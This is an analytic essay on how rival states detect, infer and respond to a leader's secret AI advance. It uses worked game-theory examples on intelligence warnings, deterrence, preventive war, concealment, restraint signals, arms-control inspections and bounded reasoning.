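Suppose a rival faces the coordination game above, so it should respond if it is more than 40% sure that the leader is secretly accelerating. It starts out 10% sure. Its intelligence service has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if there is a secret project (the hit rate) and a 20% chance if there is none (the false-alarm rate).

In 100 such situations, about 10 would involve a secret project, and the service would give a warning in 8 of them. It would also give 18 false warnings in the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 warnings would be true, so after one warning the rival should believe there is a 31% chance of a secret project. Most warnings would be false, even though the service is fairly accurate, because secret projects are rare.

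A further independent warning raises the figure to 64%. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each warning multiplies the odds by 4, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The odds rise to 4 to 9 after one warning and 16 to 9 after two. A rival that acts above 40% therefore waits after the first warning and acts after the second. If a second, equally good source instead looked and found nothing, the odds would fall by a factor of 4, and the rival's belief would return to 10%.

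Two warnings are independent if, once we know whether the project exists, hearing one doesn't change the probability of hearing the other. Real intelligence reports are rarely independent. Two agencies may have the same informant, or may both assume that anyone who buys a large number of chips must be training a huge model. An analyst who has read the first report may look harder for signs that confirm it. A leader that wants to mislead its rival can plant the same story in several places.

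Suppose there is an even chance that the second source simply repeats the first, and otherwise it is independent. After one true alarm, the chance of another is 90%, and after one false alarm it is 60%. The second warning therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the rival's estimate to exactly 40%. With any more overlap between the sources, the rival should keep waiting. If the second source always repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 31%.

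American intelligence made this mistake over Iraq. Its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly a hundred reports from him, which must have made the claim seem better supported than it was.

The starting belief also strongly affects the conclusion. Three analysts with different starting beliefs, but the same hit and false-alarm rates and independent warnings, would end up as follows.

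| Starting belief | After one warning | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

An analyst who started at 20% would recommend action after one warning, and one who started at 2% would want three. Both would be reasoning correctly, and it is hard to say which starting estimate was right, because the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, as Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance*. The hit and false-alarm rates are hard to judge too. An agency that tracks submarines can check many of its old reports against what it learned later, but no agency has a record of detecting decisive AI advances, because as far as anyone knows there haven't been any.

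### When a leader risks a secret project

The 10% starting belief should depend on how good the rival's intelligence-gathering is, because a leader is less likely to begin a secret project if it expects to get caught. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this for military programmes. One state decides whether to invest in a programme that will make it stronger later. Its adversary may miss a real programme but never sees evidence of one that doesn't exist. The adversary then decides whether to attack before power shifts.

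Debs and Monteiro find that war becomes less likely as the chance of detecting a rival's programme rises. A state whose adversary can always see its investment knows that a large one would bring an attack, so it doesn't make one and there is no war. If the adversary can't always see it, the state may invest in secret and hope to present a fait accompli. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and sometimes it will attack a state that has no programme.

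In the bargaining model, by contrast, a declining state may attack even with complete information, because the shift in power happens by itself, as it might through economic growth. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government chooses the shift and can decide against it. AI involves both kinds of shift. The American government could cancel a secret military project in response to a threat, but would find it much harder to stop half a dozen companies from improving their products.

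A small constructed game shows how good detection has to be. The leader decides whether to build a secret AI system. It pays *k* to build, gains *G* if nobody interferes, and loses *P* if the rival attacks. The rival catches a builder with probability *d*, never raises a false alarm, and attacks only when it catches someone. The leader's expected payoff from building is

*(1 − d)G − dP − k*

and it gets nothing if it doesn't build. The threat therefore deters it when

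*d > (G − k) / (G + P)*

For *G* = 4, *P* = 4 and *k* = 1, the threshold is 0.375. A rival that would detect only four in ten secret projects could therefore deter all of them, provided the leader knew the detection rate. A leader that thought the rate was two in ten would go ahead and quite possibly be attacked.

The threshold is much higher for a decisive strategic advantage, so deterrence by detection is weakest against the projects that would worry a rival most. If *G* were 40 and everything else stayed the same, the rival would have to catch at least 89% of secret projects. Raising *P* to 40 as well would lower the threshold to 49%, but the rival may not have a punishment that severe or dare to use it.

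False alarms also raise the threshold. If the rival attacks on every alarm, and a leader that isn't building triggers an alarm with probability *f*, the leader risks an attack whether it builds or not. This gives it less reason not to build, and the threshold becomes *(G − k + fP) / (G + P)*. With the earlier payoffs and a false-alarm rate of 20%, this is 0.475. The intelligence service's 80% hit rate is well above that, but its government would struggle to make the threat believable, because if the threat deterred every secret project, every alarm would be false and a sensible government would stop attacking in response.

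### Mistaken attacks

In the game without false alarms, a rival that catches only 25% of secret projects catches too few to deter the leader. If the leader always built, the rival would know that a project existed even when it detected none, and would attack anyway. If the rival always attacked, the leader would not build, to save the cost, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, the leader builds only some of the time and the rival, when it detects nothing, attacks only some of the time, so neither can predict what the other will do.

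If the rival considers an attack worthwhile when it is at least 40% sure of a secret project, the leader builds 47% of the time, and the rival attacks half the time when it has seen nothing. The rival attacks in 56% of cases, and nearly half of these attacks occur when there is no project. If the rival caught only 10% of projects, it would attack in 70% of cases, and more than half of those attacks would be mistaken. If it caught slightly more than 37.5% of projects, the leader would never build and the rival would never attack.

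These percentages are far too high to be forecasts. Governments don't choose wars at random, and the game has no bargaining and no milder responses. It does suggest that states make more mistakes when attacking has little downside. Suppose sabotage were so cheap and safe that 10% certainty was enough to justify it. With the same 25% detection rate, the rival would attack about as often as before, but 84% of its attacks would target a leader with no secret project. The leader builds much less, since otherwise the rival would always attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to rely on cyber sabotage because it is less likely than bombing to start a war. They may be right, but states might also use sabotage much more carelessly than bombing.

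Uncertainty can also make a state hesitate. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that most models of preventive war assume states can foresee shifts in power, but real states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities. When a model accounts for this, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the usual models predict. This is plausible for AI, since a government that isn't sure it is in decline has less reason to start a war it is sure will be terrible. However, this uncertainty is about how power will change, while in Debs and Monteiro it is about whether the other state is hiding something. A rival could be unsure of both, and the first would make it less likely to start a war while the second would make it more likely.

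### Watching a known programme

American and Chinese companies are publicly known to be developing advanced AI, so a rival is more likely to wonder how far a project has got than whether it exists. Bas and Coe study this problem for nuclear weapons in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can invest in a weapons programme, while another bargains with it and imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. If they reach no deal, the observer watches the programme and attacks only when the other state seems about to succeed.

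Waiting makes sense because war is expensive and the programme may stall on its own, but what happens next then depends largely on luck. The programme may make a breakthrough that the observer misses and produce a weapon earlier than anyone expected. Or the observer may wrongly suspect a breakthrough and attack a programme still years from success. In Debs and Monteiro, by contrast, a mistaken war is one against a state with no programme at all.

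Faster progress would increase the danger of surprise. Suppose the last stage of a programme takes four years on average, and a rival takes two years on average to discover that it has begun. Suppose also that success and discovery are each equally likely in any month until they happen. The chance that the programme succeeds before the rival discovers the last stage has begun is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. If the last stage of an AI project took only six months on average, and discovery still took two years, the chance would be 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. In that case, a rival that waited to act until success seemed imminent would usually act too late.

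A rival might also fail to realise that it was too late to prevent the advance. In the online appendix to their paper, Bas and Coe show that once a state's programme has produced nuclear weapons, the state observing it offers better terms and there is no war. A nuclear test shows that this has happened. AI has no obvious equivalent, so a rival might attack to prevent something that the leader already had.

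Better intelligence would help with this but can have side effects. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the paper, explains that better intelligence, sabotage or a stronger ability to attack may discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging others.

In later work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to make a deal when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, but the observer can enforce it by threatening immediate war, whereas it can back an early deal only with sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later will therefore turn down the early one and keep building. An AI leader might do the same, especially if it thought the rival could not tell when the project was nearly finished, because it might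 then get the advantage without making a deal.

### Information and carelessness in a race

A rival that learns of an advance may also respond by speeding up its own project at the expense of safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the risk also increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

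Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how strongly performance determines who wins the race. In their model, two states with different research capabilities each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its level of safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of a disaster that ruins both states is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if the other state wins without a disaster. That middle payoff is lower the more the states dislike each other.

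A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. For example, a lead of 0.1 gives the leading state a 52% chance when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more than effort, and neither state gains much by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. If each knows only its own, a weaker state takes more risks to catch up because it expects to be behind. This is never safer than knowing nothing. If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them. States have a strong reason to cut corners when the gap is small, and less reason when it is large, because the laggard then has little chance of overtaking the leader.

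The danger is greatest when decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. If it is ahead by only 0.09, it lowers its safety level to 0.1, because being more careful would let the other state overtake it, and a disaster is then 90% likely.

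Public information is therefore riskier than private information only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, it becomes riskier when decisiveness rises above about 6. Below that, the benefit of finding out that the race isn't close outweighs the danger of finding out that it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases fit their model loosely. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built more missiles rather than giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. They treat this as a race with private information, but the Americans were also wrong about the Soviet missiles, and the model doesn't include deception. Sputnik fits better. The Soviet Union launched it openly in October 1957, when the two countries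 were nearly level, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, although few of its neighbours could have joined one.

It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology develops from an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. AI companies have improved their models fairly predictably by using more computing power, which suggests high decisiveness, but the unexpectedly low cost of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that luck and ingenuity still matter. If a lead of a few months could decide everything, as Aschenbrenner thinks, then telling two hostile and closely matched countries exactly how close they are would be dangerous.

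Better detection may therefore make states less likely to start a secret project or attack by mistake, but more careless in an open race. Whether it has all these effects depends partly on what the states learn. Inspectors could confirm that neither side was hiding a large training run without revealing how well each side's best model performed. Spies collect information less selectively, and a government that learned it was only slightly behind would probably tell its own laboratories.

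## Whether the leader hides or shows its lead

A rival also learns about the leader's AI from what the leader chooses to show. Suppose the leader's AI has found a way to disable the rival's missiles before launch. If the leader announces this, the rival may back down in a crisis, but its engineers will start looking for the flaw. If the leader keeps quiet, the method will probably still work in a war, but until then the rival has no reason to be more cautious.

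### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

A cyberattack, unlike a tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call weapons like this clandestine capabilities. A clandestine capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but announcing it without evidence may not help, because the rival may think it is a bluff. Evidence good enough to convince the rival may also help it find a countermeasure.

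*Conceal or Reveal* (2019) argues that scholars have overstated the case for secrecy, at least in a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and if it doubts that its adversary would respond effectively. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed Canopy Wing, a programme to interfere with Soviet command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to hide the programme. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept those messages was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow to change their procedures.

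Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them, and American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who did make them quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost ability to track them. The case supports the theory, but historians can study only secrets that have come out, so they probably know least about the capabilities that states hid best.

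A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but fed them misleading technical information, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, therefore objects to treating concealing and revealing as an either/or choice. He adds that extreme secrecy also has a military drawback, because a force that can't practise with a weapon may use it badly.

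AI makes it easier to show an effect without revealing the method. For example, a leader can show that its model finds unknown flaws in software without disclosing which flaws it has found in the rival's networks. The rival can still respond by fixing its software faster and copying the model, but it won't know where to look first. The leader also gains little from hiding the general ability for long, because open models catch up in cyber operations within months.

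Green and Long's conditions suggest that a leader would be more secretive about AI that could locate mobile missile launchers in existing satellite images, because the leader could not easily replace this capability and the rival could counter it cheaply with netting and decoys. If leaders follow this logic, a rival will learn least about some of the advances that most threaten its nuclear deterrent.

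A leader may also reveal a capability so that its rival wastes money responding to it. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can disclose just enough to provoke a rival into spending on countermeasures against something the rival only partly understands. This could backfire with AI, because a rival that overestimates the leader's capability might choose sabotage over an expensive defence.

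### Profiting from looking weak

By late November 1950, China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding men, animals and equipment from aircraft by day. American commanders thought they faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". The UN forces launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas, and the Chinese defeated it.

China's secrecy is puzzling because it would probably have preferred the Americans to stay away, and showing its army might have deterred them. Slantchev argues in *Feigning Weakness* (2010) that China had to weigh that chance against the risk of exposing its troops to American air power. Historians disagree about whether China could have deterred the advance, but any state whose strength depends on surprise faces the same dilemma.

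In an invented example of his model, a state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. It demands a share of a prize, and its opponent either accepts or goes to war, which costs each side 10% of the prize. Before fighting, the opponent can mobilise, which costs it another 5% and cuts a strong state's chance of winning from 90% to 70%. A weak state wins 30% of the time either way. The opponent therefore mobilises only if it thinks the state is more than 25% likely to be strong.

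In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands 55% of the prize. A strong state demands 85% two-thirds of the time and 55% the rest of the time. The opponent knows that only a strong state would demand 85%, and it responds by mobilising and fighting in 80% of cases. It rejects a demand of 55% only 40% of the time, but then it fights unprepared. Either demand is worth 65% of the prize to the strong state on average. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds similar behaviour in a model of diplomacy, where resolved states sometimes imitate unresolved ones to catch the other side unprepared.

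A rival should therefore not be too reassured when the leader asks for little. In the example, a modest demand lowers the opponent's estimate of the chance that the state is strong only from 50% to 25%. An AI leader that made only mild demands over trade or territory might be behind in military AI, or it might be waiting for a better moment.

Slantchev finds that a strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise would do its opponent more damage. An opponent with more to lose from being unprepared mobilises on weaker suspicion, so the strong state has to demand even less to avoid alarming it. Feints are more common when mobilising is expensive.

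This seems to contradict Green and Long, who expect more secrecy when countermeasures are cheap. Countermeasures differ, though, in how much the rival must know to take them. A rival can't repair a particular flaw in its missiles until it knows about the flaw, so the leader has reason to keep the flaw secret. But the rival needs only a vague suspicion to send more submarines to sea or repair its software faster. If such general precautions are cheap, a sensible rival will take them whatever the leader says, and the leader will gain less from hiding its strength.

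### Promising not to exploit the lead

A leader that can't hide its lead might try to show that it would never use it to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest call this restraint, and their appendices model it as a game with four steps:

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which, but the rival knows only the odds.
2. The leader chooses a signal of restraint, which may be costly.
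3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which ends the game.
4. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

In the version called tying hands, the leader loses *m* only if it exploits its advantage, for example because it breaks a public promise and loses its reputation. Each side loses *c* in a war. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival loses *V_B*, which is more than *c*, and an aggressive leader gets *V_D − m*. A restrained leader gains nothing from exploitation. If the leader doesn't exploit its advantage, both sides get 0.

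In an invented example, each side would lose 20 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if the leader exploited it. An aggressive leader would gain 60 from exploitation but lose 10 for breaking a promise not to exploit the rival. The rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive. If a promise would prevent a war, an aggressive leader would make one, wait until it had its advantage, and then break the promise for a net gain of 50. A restrained leader would make the same promise, so the promise doesn't change the rival's estimate. The rival would lose 30 on average by waiting but only 20 by going to war, so it attacks, even though there is a 70% chance that the leader would have left it alone.

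If the penalty for breaking the promise were 60 or more, even an aggressive leader would keep the promise. The rival could then safely wait, even though it still wouldn't know which kind of leader it faced.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation |
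| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | AI chips in escrow abroad |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. In the example, a restrained leader would spend up to 20 to prevent a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive leader would spend up to 80, because preventing the war would save it 20 and let it gain 60 later, so it could match anything a restrained leader would spend. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Sending troops can show that a state is willing to fight, because a weakly committed state won't accept the expense, but no similar expense shows that a state will hold back.

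The two kinds of leader behave differently only if the aggressive one strongly dislikes leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. With tying hands or reducible costs, it might then refuse to make the promise. In the example, this requires a penalty of at least 80 and an aggressive leader that would lose at least 20 by not exploiting its advantage. The rival infers from the refusal that the leader is aggressive, and attacks. A penalty that makes every leader behave well is therefore more useful than one that exposes aggressive ones.

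### Why the penalty may be too small

Patell and Guest call one difficulty the power-shift problem. A penalty of 60 for breaking a promise might look sufficient today, but if AI multiplied the leader's wealth and military power, the prize might be worth 600 by the time the leader could take it. The penalty might also shrink. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries would have less power to punish a state that had outgrown them.

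Escrow is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But chips that are very valuable today might be a small loss to a state with a decisive advantage, which might also be able to take them back by force.

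The type-shift problem is that a restrained government can become aggressive, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones. Suppose the rival is certain that the present government is restrained, but there is a probability *p* that it will have become aggressive by the time it has its advantage. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival will then wait only if

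*p ≤ c / V_B*

which is 20% in the example.

The formula is right if nothing restrains the future government. But Patell and Guest apply it to the tying-hands case, in which the penalty was already large enough to stop an aggressive leader. The same penalty should stop a leader that becomes aggressive later, unless its new government values the prize more or cares less about the penalty, which is quite possible. If it valued the prize at 90 instead of 60, a penalty of 60 would no longer be enough. Still, uncertainty about future leaders doesn't always prevent agreements. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* identifies ways leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

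Real rivals may also need less reassurance than the model implies. Suppose the rival in the example saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the leader would get one if so, and a 30% chance that the leader would then exploit it. The overall chance of exploitation would be 7.5%, well below the 20% at which war becomes worthwhile, so the rival would wait even without a promise. Patell and Guest reasonably conclude that modest measures, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force, might then be enough to keep a worried rival from attacking.

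Reassurance can conflict with secrecy, however. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of AI weapons in special access programmes, the Pentagon's most secret projects, but they acknowledge that rivals might learn from the announcement of such a reform that the weapons were coming. A leader also can't credibly promise restraint with a capability that it denies having.

### What inspectors would see

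If the rival could verify what the leader was building, it would have less need to trust the leader's promises. But states rarely agree to limit their arms, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns the base's layout.

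In their model, one state promises not to build new arms and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. Ignoring the discounting of future payoffs, the first state complies if

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k*

where *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the other state can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the new arms instead of being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. Success becomes public at once, so a state that cheats loses the reward if it either succeeds or gets caught.

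For example, let *λ* = 10%, *S* = 5, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, which makes the right-hand side 3. If spies and satellites detect 20% of unsuccessful attempts, the left-hand side is 1.4, and the state cheats. It will comply only if the detection rate rises to about 56%. Reaching that rate may require inspectors, and if the inspectors would learn too much about its defences, the state will prefer no agreement.

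Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. The powers still agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, though the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they revealed little.

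The trade-off looks worse for AI than for missiles. An inspector can't leave with a missile, but one with full access to an AI laboratory might copy the model or learn how to train another. The inspection could then give the rival the leader's advantage. Even a visit to the data centre could show a saboteur which parts of the cooling system to attack. Patell and Guest add that the rival would have to verify the systems it knows about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking much of the country's computing power.

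Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses often look identical and are closely connected. A nuclear reactor is a distinctive building with few uses, but the same AI model can write accounting software and plan air strikes. To verify limits on military use, inspectors would have to examine the civilian economy too. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe had already noted that states want to limit dangerous military technology without losing its civilian benefits.

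Their solution is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, special hardware or distinct safety rules. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, help with compliance costs, or shut other companies out of valuable markets. This seems useful for systems that armies deploy openly. It would do less to reveal a secret lead, because a state preparing a surprise cyberattack would leave off the watermark, and a company could move a civilian model to military work after an inspection.

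More limited inspections look better. An electricity meter that can distinguish training from ordinary use reveals much less than a tour of the laboratory. A rival could use it to check, without reading the model's code, whether a site is drawing more power than its owner declared. But a meter can't detect a better algorithm, so it would be most useful for agreements about the size of training runs.

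### Whether AI favours the hider or the finder

AI could make the leader's secrets easier to find. It can examine far more satellite photographs, shipping records and intercepted messages than human analysts can. It can also break into networks, at least when nobody is watching for intruders, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test. That test simulated the general kind of network on which AI laboratories keep their most valuable secrets.

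A leader that hides its lead can use the same technology to detect spies and produce convincing fakes. In the earlier example of an intelligence service with a 20% false-alarm rate, one warning raised the rival's estimate from 10% to 31%. If false documents and decoy purchases doubled the false-alarm rate to 40%, one warning would raise the estimate to only 18%. The leader can therefore hide a real project among fake ones without making it invisible, but it risks a nervous rival attacking a fake one.

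Automated research could also reduce the number of people who know the secret. In a laboratory of a thousand scientists, any one of them might talk or take a job with a competitor. If AI systems did most of the work, perhaps a few dozen people would understand the latest method. The rival would then depend more on stealing files and less on recruiting people.

AI will probably help the rival find equipment more than it helps the leader hide it, because a large data centre has to draw power and give off heat whatever its owner says about it. With capabilities, AI will probably help the leader more, because they can exist entirely in files that few people see. The leader also starts with an advantage in both hiding and finding, since it has the better AI. The rival may be using models that are several months old to detect fakes made by newer ones. The leader could lose this advantage if the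 rival steals its model, but the rival would first have to get past defences that the model helped build.

### Companies that advertise their models

Private companies make it harder for a government to hide its lead because they publicize their results to attract customers and investors. A president who wanted China to think American AI was weak would have to explain why American companies kept announcing record results. Chinese officials can learn from OpenAI's public "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra that the company considers the model extremely dangerous, but not which flaws the model has found.

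Foreign governments may also treat these announcements as evidence of American power, even if the US government has little to do with them. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's success with AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go, as an extension of American state power. The link between AI companies and the US government has since become more direct, as the Pentagon has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

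But advertising doesn't give rivals an accurate picture. Companies have reason to exaggerate, and an impressive product may not be a useful weapon. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck, so they looked more powerful than American ships, which were better but kept their missiles inside the hull. A benchmark score may likewise impress foreign officials more than it should, while a less visible improvement in how an army uses its models may matter more in a war.

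The US government could still keep a military version of a public model secret, along with the data it was trained on and the operations it supported. Hiding the underlying model would be much harder, because the government would have to compensate companies for lost sales and persuade their employees not to talk.

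## How a rival can overlook an option in plain view

A leader may hide nothing and still meet no response, because its rival never thinks of one that would work. The concept of a best response rules this out by assuming that a government knows every action open to it and what each would lead to, draws the right conclusions from what the other side does, and acts as a single agent. Real governments can fall short of any of these assumptions, and economists have measured some of these failures in experiments.

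In a constructed game, a leader gets a payoff of 2 if it holds back. If it races, it gets 5 if its rival waits and 0 if the rival sabotages the project. The rival sees any race begin and prefers sabotage to waiting. A leader that expects the rival to choose its best response therefore holds back, since 2 is more than 0, and neither a race nor sabotage occurs.

### Too few steps of reasoning

Working out what people expect others to do often helps predict what they will do themselves. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how far people take this reasoning. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average won about $13. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all guess 22, it is about 15. The only equilibrium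 is for everyone to choose 0.

Nobody chose 0 in the first round, and the average guess was 37. In these sessions, and in others where the target was half the average, almost half the guesses were close to the first or second step of the reasoning. Only 6–10% reached the third step or beyond.

Economists call this pattern level-k thinking. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead have each player assume that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. Everyone therefore believes that they have thought harder than anyone else. The share of players who take *k* steps is

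*f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!*

where *τ* (tau) is the average number of steps. The estimates for 24 guessing experiments average 1.6, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable figure for other games. With that figure, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and about a fifth take more.

In five other sets of games, the mean squared errors of equilibrium predictions were 2 to 14 times as large as those of the cognitive hierarchy model. This comparison favors the model because Camerer and colleagues chose *τ* to fit the data. But the model still did better than equilibrium theory when they estimated *τ* from four of the sets and predicted the fifth. The improvement was tiny in one set, where players decided whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Equilibrium theory worked well there even though the players had no chance to learn, so people don't always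 need many steps of reasoning to get close to an equilibrium.

In the race game, a leader that takes one step of reasoning assumes that the rival chooses at random. Racing then seems worth 2.5, so it races. A leader that takes two steps thinks 60% of rivals would sabotage and the other 40% choose at random, so half of those would sabotage too. It therefore expects sabotage 80% of the time, which makes racing worth only 1, and it holds back. Leaders that take more steps also hold back. If *τ* is 1.5, about 45% of leaders race, including half of those that choose at random, whereas standard theory predicts that none will.

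The rival needs only one step of reasoning if it can wait until the race begins. But sabotage takes months to prepare, so the rival may have to predict the race beforehand. To do that, it has to imagine the leader's position, including what the leader expects the rival to do.

### Failing to ask why the other side acted

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models players who correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter *χ* (chi) measures this error, from 0 for a player who makes no error to 1 for a player who learns nothing from what others do.

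In one of their examples, a buyer can buy a used car for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, and only the seller knows which. The seller will accept $1,000 only if the car is worthless, so a sensible buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer ignores what the seller's willingness to sell implies about the car, values it at $1,500 and buys it. A buyer makes this mistake whenever *χ* is above two-thirds.

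A rival could misread a leader's silence in the same way. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader's new model has a dangerous military capability. A leader with such a model never publishes its test results, and a leader without one withholds them a quarter of the time for commercial reasons. In 100 such cases, 20 leaders would be silent because of the capability and another 20 for commercial reasons, so silence should raise the rival's estimate to 50%. A cursed rival arrives at

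*(1 − χ) × 50% + χ × 20%*

which is 35% if *χ* is 0.5. If the rival responds only when it is more than 40% sure, any *χ* above one third will stop it from acting.

The same error makes a rival slow to accept reassurance. If the leader publishes its results, the chance of a hidden capability falls to zero in this example, but a rival with *χ* = 0.5 would still put it at 10%. The error can also make a rival miss an option. If the leader suddenly posts guards at one electricity substation, the rival ought to wonder what would happen if that substation failed, but it may not.

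Eyster and Rabin tested their model on data from experiments with trading, auctions, voting and disclosure. Apart from one condition in one experiment, any *χ* between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than standard equilibrium. Much of the evidence concerns the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction pays too much for a prize that the others' low bids suggested was worth less. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, propose limited depth of reasoning as another explanation. Bidders have also overpaid in experiments where wrong beliefs about the other bidders could hardly be the cause. The mistake is well established but its cause is less certain, so a *χ* estimated from auctions may be a poor guide to how intelligence services read a rival's silence.

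### Options nobody has in mind

A player who reasons too few steps ahead or is cursed still knows all the options, but an unaware player has never thought of some of them. It may still choose well among the options it has thought of, so its behaviour can look entirely rational.

*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) uses an example to show that being unaware of something is different from thinking it very unlikely. A decision-maker has to choose between two policies, and the right choice depends on a fact that only her adviser can see. They have the same interests, and the adviser would suffer badly for giving a false recommendation. He recommends the policy she didn't expect. If she had considered the fact behind it but given it a probability of zero, she now changes her mind, because nothing else would explain a sensible adviser's behaviour.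 If she has never conceived of that fact, she concludes that he is behaving irrationally and ignores him.

A president who had never thought of a data centre as a military target might react this way to a warning about one. Unlike the adviser in the example, who can only name a policy, a real adviser could explain the reasons for it, but only if the president gave him the time.

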